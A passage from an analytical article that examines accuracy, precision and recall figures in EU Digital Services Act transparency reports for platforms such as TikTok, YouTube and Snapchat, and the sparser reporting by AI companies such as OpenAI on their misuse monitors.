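| Random audits | No public account | Periodic human checks, method unclear |
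| Compensation | A refund in at least one reported case | Repaired subscriptions and credits after the June fault |

The companies may do more in private. But users can't rely on a safeguard they don't know about, and outsiders can't check whether it works.

### Accuracy figures in EU reports

The EU already requires online services to publish figures on their automated moderation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) asks for accuracy, precision and recall for each system. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, and recall is the share of rule-breaking content that the system caught. Companies can choose how to calculate the figures but must explain their method. "Where possible", they should also describe how errors vary between groups, such as demographic categories.

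The very large platforms published their first harmonised transparency reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) in early 2026. In *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the European Commission said that people could now easily compare how many moderation decisions platforms make in areas such as fraud. It is harder to compare how accurate those decisions are.

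Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures for the second half of 2025. If a platform calculated all three on the same content, they also reveal how much of that content broke the rules:

share that broke the rules = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision)

The last column of the table gives the result, which is approximate because most platforms rounded their figures.

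| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |

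If 96% of the content in TikTok's test broke the rules, a system that removed everything would have had a precision of 96%, only slightly below TikTok's 97.6%. Of every 1,000 items in such a test, only about 36 would have been harmless, and TikTok's system would have wrongly removed about 22 of them. The estimate of 22 is very sensitive to rounding, and TikTok may have used different samples for different figures. Still, TikTok most likely tested mainly content that its systems had already flagged. If so, the figures are a poor guide to how often the platform removes an ordinary harmless video.

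YouTube's figures show why accuracy is a poor measure when misuse is rare. Out of a million items, roughly 10,800 would have broken the rules, and the system would have caught about 16. It was still right 98.9% of the time, because nearly everything it left alone was harmless. Such low recall is hard to believe, so YouTube may have calculated it in an unusual way. Snapchat's stated precision, recall and accuracy can't all describe the same content, because that precision and recall would require accuracy of at least about 89%.

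Even a precision of 97.6% leaves a lot of mistakes on a large platform. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). If the precision was the same as in the previous six months, about 2.3 million of those automatic removals were wrong.

Appeals provide a rough check on TikTok's 97.6% precision figure. According to Maynard, TikTok received 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025 and reversed its decision in 46.2% of cases, or about 7.1 million. Trujillo and colleagues counted 259 million actions that TikTok took on its own initiative under its rules in the same period. The reversals equal about 2.8% of these actions, slightly more than the 2.4% error rate that the precision figure implies, and they exclude mistakes that nobody appealed. Both percentages can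 be right, because the complaints also cover other kinds of decision, including those made by people. But the comparison gives reason to doubt that 97.6% describes TikTok's moderation as a whole.

Changes in method make it hard to track a platform's accuracy over time. In its report for the last quarter of 2023, TikTok counted an automated decision as accurate unless someone overturned it, so wrongful removals that users didn't contest counted as correct. By this measure, accuracy was 98.6%. TikTok reported 99.2% for the first half of 2025 and, under the common template, 91.8% six months later. The reported error rate rose from 0.8% to 8.2%, probably because TikTok changed what it measured.

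Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* gives an example of how little appeals reveal about the number of mistakes. In late 2024, Meta's removals of sexual content roughly doubled in a single quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was wrongly removing more posts, but it doesn't show how many. Davy, a former data scientist in this field, says that platforms already calculate precision and recall internally. He considers the accuracy figures they have published under EU law essentially meaningless.

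The reports also give little information about differences between groups. Very large platforms are supposed to break the figures down by official EU language, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, which can hide poor results for speakers of minority languages. Even a breakdown by official language wouldn't reveal errors against dialect speakers or people whose first language isn't an official one, such as Arabic speakers in France.

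AI companies have published less than this. The accuracy section of OpenAI's EU report for 2024 gives the relative improvement in its moderation model but no error rate for its automated systems. The cover letter to the 2025 report mentions safeguards against mistaken decisions, and OpenAI refers readers to separate data files for the figures.

When ChatGPT's additional duties start in January 2027, OpenAI will have to provide independent audits as well as regular reports, at least for the search function, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note. For misuse monitors, the most useful figures would be error rates from random samples of real use, given separately for blocks, bans and reports to authorities. An audit won't necessarily produce these. Davy found that the first audits of very large platforms hardly dealt with how to measure whether moderation works, so regulators would probably have to ask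 OpenAI for the figures explicitly.
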